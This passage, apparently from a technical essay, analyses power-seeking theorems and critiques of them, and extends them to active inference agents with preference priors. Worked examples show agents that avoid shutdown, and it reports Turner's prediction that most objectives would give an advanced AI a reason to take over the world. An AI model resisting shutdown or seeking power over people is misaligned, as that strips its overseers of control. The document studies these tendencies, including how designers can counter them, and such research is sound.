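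Thorstad (2026) explains the two main theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose a hall offers a relabelled copy of every future that a cupboard offers, and perhaps more. The hall then has at least as much power as the cupboard under most permutations of the rewards. Entering the hall is also optimal at least as often as entering the cupboard, provided the agent can't reach those futures by another route. Researchers often model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

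### Which decision rules the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this argument needs very little from maximisation. Write p(X | θ) for the probability that a decision rule picks an outcome in the set X when its goal is θ. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here death, and B the larger one, here the two fruits. The argument works for any rule that is retargetable, meaning that permuting the goal can move the rule's choice from A to B. The full definition requires n permutations that meet three conditions for every version of the goal that favours A:

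- Each permutation produces a goal that favours B.
- The agent could have any of the goals produced this way.
- Two different permutations never produce the same goal, even from different starting goals.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many goals favouring B as favouring A. Permuting each goal that favours A gives n goals that favour B, and the condition about different permutations prevents double counting. A rule that always heads for the ghost isn't retargetable, because its choice doesn't depend on the goal.

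One can usually check this by looking at the outcomes. B contains n copies of A if n swaps of outcomes each turn A into a different part of B, and no swap changes the parts that the others produce. Each swap must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged. For example, the two fruits contain two copies of death because death can be swapped with either fruit.

The proof covers seven decision rules. One picks at random among tied best outcomes, which in Pac-Man is the same as taking the best outcome. The table gives the Pac-Man counts for the other six.

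| Decision rule | Favour life | Favour death | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice at temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and take the better | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing: pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantilising: pick at random from the top two thirds | 2 | 0 | 4 |

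Boltzmann choice gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is its utility and T the temperature. Above a temperature of about 10.4, all six versions favour life, because the two fruits together are more probable than death even when death is best. Turner and Tadepalli state in a caption that two thirds of the versions also favour life under satisficing, where an agent settles for an outcome that is "good enough". But according to the numbers above the caption, only one third do, and the rest are ties. No version favours death, so the theorem still holds and satisficing doesn't remove the tendency.

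To be retargetable, a rule must also be competent. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an ideal planner rewarded for the screen it sees at step 1,000 leaves the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in its rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will leave the first one if the rewards for a key and a sword are swapped, because the sword is in another room.

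The result also depends on what the goal assigns value to. Suppose that four of an agent's five opening moves are fatal and the fifth is safe. Most ways of assigning value to the moves themselves favour a fatal one, whereas most ways of assigning value to later outcomes favour the safe one. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for agents that value outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can take on many tasks. An active inference agent that pursues whatever P* its users write is retargetable by design. The theorem covers agents whose P* people can freely change, yet people's ability to inspect and change P* is one of the main safety arguments for active inference.

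### Replacing the utility function with P*

Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss preference priors, and no published proof appears to cover them. The derivation and worked examples below are new and haven't been peer reviewed. The goal θ is now P*, and its orbit contains every distribution obtained by permuting P*'s probabilities among the outcomes. Each of these still sums to one, so the agent could have any of them as its goal.

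In the easiest case, the preferences concern observations and the agent learns nothing from them, so G reduces to minus the expected value of ln P*. If all plans fit the past equally well, the softmax gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(expected ln P*). This is Boltzmann choice with ln P* as the utility and a temperature of 1, so the theorem applies directly.

If each plan in Pac-Man leads to a known outcome that the agent sees clearly, the softmax selects each outcome with its probability under P*. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, four of the six permutations make life more likely than death, and two make death more likely. With 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, all six make life more likely, because death's probability never exceeds one half. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan chooses death in two of the six permutations under either prior.

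Risk alone takes more work, because KL divergence includes the entropy of the prediction as well as the expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about rules based on expected utility therefore doesn't cover it. However, their appendix contains a more general lemma, which doesn't mention expected utility and needs only four things:

- Permuting the outcomes and the goal together leaves the rule's score for a set of options unchanged.
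- Adding options to a set never lowers its score.
- Every permutation of a possible goal is also a possible goal.
- The larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.

For a rule that chooses from a fixed menu, a companion lemma adds that the swaps must leave the whole menu unchanged.

The KL divergence is a sum over outcomes, so permuting Q and P* in the same way reorders its terms without changing the total. Suppose the agent's plan gives death and the cherry probability 0.5 each, and P* gives death 0.5, the cherry 0.3 and the apple 0.2. The risk is 0.26 nats, and it stays the same if we swap death and the apple in both distributions.

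The score of a set is the probability that the softmax picks a plan from it. This probability depends only on the KL divergences, so it doesn't change under a joint permutation. Adding plans from the menu to a set can't lower the probability of picking from it. The lemma therefore applies, and goals that favour the larger set outnumber goals that favour the smaller one by the same n-to-one ratio. The same argument applies to an agent that takes the plan with the lowest risk, and to one that accepts any plan whose risk falls below a threshold.

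This guarantee holds whether the prior is soft or hard. A soft prior limits how much an agent gains from extra power, but the theorem concerns only how many versions of the prior favour each side.

The lemma doesn't generally apply to a planner that steers towards a goal image, because the planner minimises a distance, and swapping two states changes their distances to all the others. But if the planner can reach every goal exactly, and there is one shutdown state and 70 others, then 70 of the 71 possible goals require it to keep running. An agent that only minimises surprise has no P* to permute. Its model comes from experience, so permuting the model would mean giving the agent a different history.

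### Spreading probability strengthens the tendency

For an agent that minimises risk, the entropy term can make the tendency towards life stronger than it is for a utility maximiser. Suppose the agent must keep to a set of outcomes X but can spread its probability within X as it likes. It does best by copying the proportions in P*, so that Q(x) = P*(x)/P*(X). Then Q(x)/P*(x) is the same for every outcome in X, and the risk is

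least risk within X = −ln P*(X).

Only the total probability that P* gives to X matters, however many outcomes share it.

Suppose P* gives death a probability of 0.3 and each of seventy living outcomes 0.01. If the agent must pick a single outcome, death scores 1.20 nats and any living outcome scores 4.61, so the agent, which prefers lower scores, chooses death. Now suppose it can also enter a tunnel that leads to one of the seventy living outcomes at random. The tunnel scores −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, so the agent enters the tunnel and lives. A maximiser of expected ln P* would still choose death, because the tunnel gives it an average of ln 0.01, the same as any single living outcome.

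This P* has 71 versions, since any of the 71 outcomes can receive the 0.3. If the agent must pick a single outcome, it chooses life under 70 versions and death under one. If it can spread its probability among the living outcomes, it chooses life under all 71. In general, an agent that can spread its probability this way chooses certain death over life only if P* gives death a probability above one half.

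The tendency appears even when P* gives every outcome the same probability. Tarsney sets aside utility functions that value everything equally, because a system with such a function seems to have no goals. An expected-utility maximiser with one is indifferent between death and life. But if P* gives death, the cherry and the apple a third each, the risk is 1.10 nats for certain death and 0.41 for an even chance of either fruit. An agent that minimises risk therefore chooses to live, even though it doesn't value life, the cherry or the apple more than death.

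These comparisons assume that the agent must commit to either survival or death. If it could leave the outcome to chance, the agent whose P* gives death a probability of 0.3 would do best to die with that probability, which would bring its risk to zero. Averaged over the 71 versions of P*, the agent's chance of dying would be one in 71. Most versions would make survival likely, but none would make certain survival the agent's best choice.

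### Noise and novelty

Adding ambiguity can reverse the result. When preferences concern states, G adds the expected noise of the observations in each state, which doesn't depend on P*. Permuting P* reassigns preferences among the states without changing the noise in each one, so a joint permutation no longer preserves the score.

Suppose P* contains the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After Pac-Man dies, the screen is always blank, so death has no ambiguity. In either living state, the sensor gives one of two readings with equal probability, which adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity. The agent picks one outcome with certainty. Each row of the table stands for two permutations.

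| P*(death) | Highest P* among the fruits | G for death | G for the better fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.90 | Death |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.39 | Death |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.39 | Life |

Death now wins four permutations out of six. The result changes in the middle row, where the better fruit's advantage in P* is only ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51 nats. A sensor with two possible readings that is wrong 21% of the time is just noisy enough to cancel that advantage. If the noise were the same in all three states, it would not affect the comparison, and life would win four permutations again.

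This is the dark-room problem applied to survival. Being off involves very little noise, so a version of G that penalises noise counts in favour of being off. Letting the agent spread its probability can restore the usual result. If the agent can enter a tunnel that leads to the two fruits in the right proportions, the middle row becomes 1.20 for death and 1.05 for life, and four permutations favour life again.

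Noise also matters when the preferences concern observations, although G then has no separate penalty for it. Suppose death always produces a blank screen, while each of two living states produces its own reading 80% of the time and the other's 20% of the time. P* gives the three readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in some order. In the two permutations that give the blank screen 0.4, dying scores 0.92 nats. The best living plan scores 1.02, because it produces the 0.1 reading a fifth of the time. An agent that takes the lowest-scoring plan then favours death in four of the six permutations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no swap of readings turns the certain blank screen into an 80–20 mixture, so the living options contain no copy of the dead one.

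Novelty, by contrast, favours staying alive, because a dead agent learns nothing. Suppose the observations are noiseless, P* again contains the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and staying alive teaches the agent something about the world. If the novelty is worth more than 0.51 nats, the agent favours life under all six permutations of P*, including the two that give death the highest probability. But novelty fades as the agent learns, while sensor noise remains. An agent with a noisy sensor might therefore favour life under most permutations at first and death under most of them later, without any change to P*.

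Turner and Tadepalli also say they don't see how to apply their result to partially observed worlds with infinitely many states. This limit doesn't affect the small discrete models that active inference researchers often use, but it may affect a robot in the real world.

### From most goals to catastrophe

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws on these theorems to predict that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He also thought that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

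Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of supporting such claims, and separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

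Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent may find power useful and still be unwilling to take it from people. The 2021 paper conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but doesn't prove it. An agent can also gain options without taking them from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power.

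With preference priors, the pursuit of options is in some cases even weaker evidence of catastrophe. The theorem counts how many versions of P* favour more options, but doesn't measure how strongly. For an agent that minimises risk and can spread its probability freely, options that cover 99% of P* bring the risk down to 0.01 nats. Gaining every remaining option, including any that involve control over people, would improve its score by at most that much. If its present options cover only 1% of P*, it could gain up to 4.6 nats per step. The theorem can therefore count two agents the same way even when only one of them would do much to gain more options.

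Thorstad uses the Dreamland example to challenge the practice of counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this reasoning gives designers an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly the same, but this abandons the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive.

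Suppose P* gives shutdown 0.3 and each of seventy living outcomes 0.01, and we divide shutdown into 100 sleeping states of 0.003 each. If the agent can spread its probability within either side, its choice doesn't change, because sleep still scores 1.20 nats and life still scores 0.36. But before the division, every version of P* in the orbit favoured life, and afterwards more than 99.9% favour sleep. The count changes because it depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, while this agent's behaviour depends on the total probability on each side.

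### Which goals to count

Going from "most versions of a goal" to "most agents" requires a reason to think that agents' goals are spread across the orbit. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses ordinary expected-utility theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. But removing people may also remove options, since the agent then has fewer others to interact with.

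The bias against chance can reverse for an agent that minimises risk. Suppose the agent can have outcome a for certain, outcome b for certain, or a coin toss between c and d. P* assigns the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four outcomes, which can be done in 24 ways. A maximiser of expected ln P* chooses the coin toss in four of them, because the average of two values is rarely higher than both of the others. A minimiser of risk chooses it in 16, because the coin toss's entropy lowers its risk by 0.69 nats. This holds when the agent sees the result clearly. If the randomness were only sensor noise and the preferences concerned observations, G would give the utility maximiser's answer.

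In a discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow suggested that critics should target how he spreads probability over desires, and asked them which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney deliberately assumes very little about this distribution. In his model, every permutation of a utility function is equally likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. An agent that finds nearly everything acceptable wants the power to prevent a disaster, while one that finds nearly everything disappointing wants the power to bring about a rare success.

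His example, which has four outcomes, carries over to preference priors. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. The table gives the lowest risk, in nats, for an agent that doesn't randomise between these choices.

| Preference prior | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
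|---|---|---|
| 0.333 on three outcomes, 0.001 on the last | 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.997 on one outcome, 0.001 on each of the others | 3.51 | 2.21 |

Neither situation gives the agent more power in a sense that predicts both choices. Tarsney thinks the ranking problem matters less if an agent could gain near-absolute power, which almost any expected-utility maximiser would find attractive. But for an agent that minimises risk, near-absolute power is worth no more than the ability to match P*.

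*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If we consider only risk, we can define this precisely, since a plan promotes the goal if it lowers the KL divergence from P*. Making the most preferred outcome more probable can therefore work against the goal. For example, the agent with a target of 0.9 prefers an 80% chance of success to a 99% chance.

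### Designed, learned and evolved priors

Thorstad's strongest objection is that we can't infer what an agent will do from permutations of its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to live a life of crime. In his earlier paper, he similarly argues that people use judgement when they build an agent, so what would happen if they used none isn't a good guide to the result.

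The objection applies fully to a P* that someone wrote by hand. The designer of the greenhouse agent had a reason to give a warm greenhouse a probability of 0.9, and was not equally likely to give it 0.1. Designers are much more likely to mistakenly write 0.9 when the right figure is 0.83 than to swap the probabilities of warmth and cold.

Permutations have a clear meaning when people use one agent for many tasks. Suppose a delivery robot can end its day in any of 70 rooms or switched off in a cupboard, and each of 71 errands puts 0.999 of P* on a different one of these places. Seventy of the errands require the robot to keep running. If the remaining 0.001 is divided equally among the other 70 places, being switched off during one of those errands has a probability of about 0.000014 under P* and adds 11.2 nats of surprisal. Nobody needs to have chosen that number, because it follows from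 treating "off" like any other place.

The designer can prevent this by reserving the same share of P* for being off in every errand. With 0.1 reserved, being switched off always adds 2.3 nats. Moving another outcome's value onto "off" then no longer produces a possible goal, so the theorem doesn't apply. The robot will still prefer to finish its errand, but the designer now decides how strongly. Reserving 0.5 would make it roughly indifferent.

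It is harder to judge whether the theorems hold for agents that learn their goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) replaces the full orbit with the goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals and shows, under simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because training rules out many permutations. But the result still depends on an assumption about how likely the remaining goals are, and Thorstad notes that it concerns avoiding shutdown rather than seeking power over people.

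A learned P* can acquire a bias against shutdown for a reason that doesn't involve counting goals. Suppose an agent learns P* by keeping a tally of what it observes, as in the simplest design that Torresan and colleagues mention. It distinguishes ten outcomes, including being off, and starts each tally at one. It then makes 1,000 observations, all while running, because it can't observe anything while off. P*(off) is now one in 1,010, and certain shutdown adds 6.9 nats. The agent disfavours shutdown only because its records leave out the time it spent off. A designer can correct this by adding shutdowns to the tally by hand.

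Evolution filtered priors in a similar way. Animals whose fixed priors favoured death left few descendants, so we should expect living animals to avoid death, as they do, even if most permutations of their P* would favour it. Richard Dawkins observed in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive, so most permutations would favour death if each arrangement of an animal's matter counted as a separate outcome.
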